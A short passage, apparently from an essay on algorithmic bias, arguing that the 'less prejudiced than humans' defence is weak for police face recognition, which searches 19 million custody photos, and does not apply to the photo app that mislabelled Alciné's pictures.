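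The defence is weaker for face recognition. Without the software, British police could not compare a suspect's picture with 19 million custody photographs by eye, so many of the people it falsely matches would never have come under suspicion. Avoiding prejudice can't justify that risk, so police have to justify it by the crimes they solve. The defence doesn't apply to the photo app, because nobody had been sorting Alciné's pictures before the software did.
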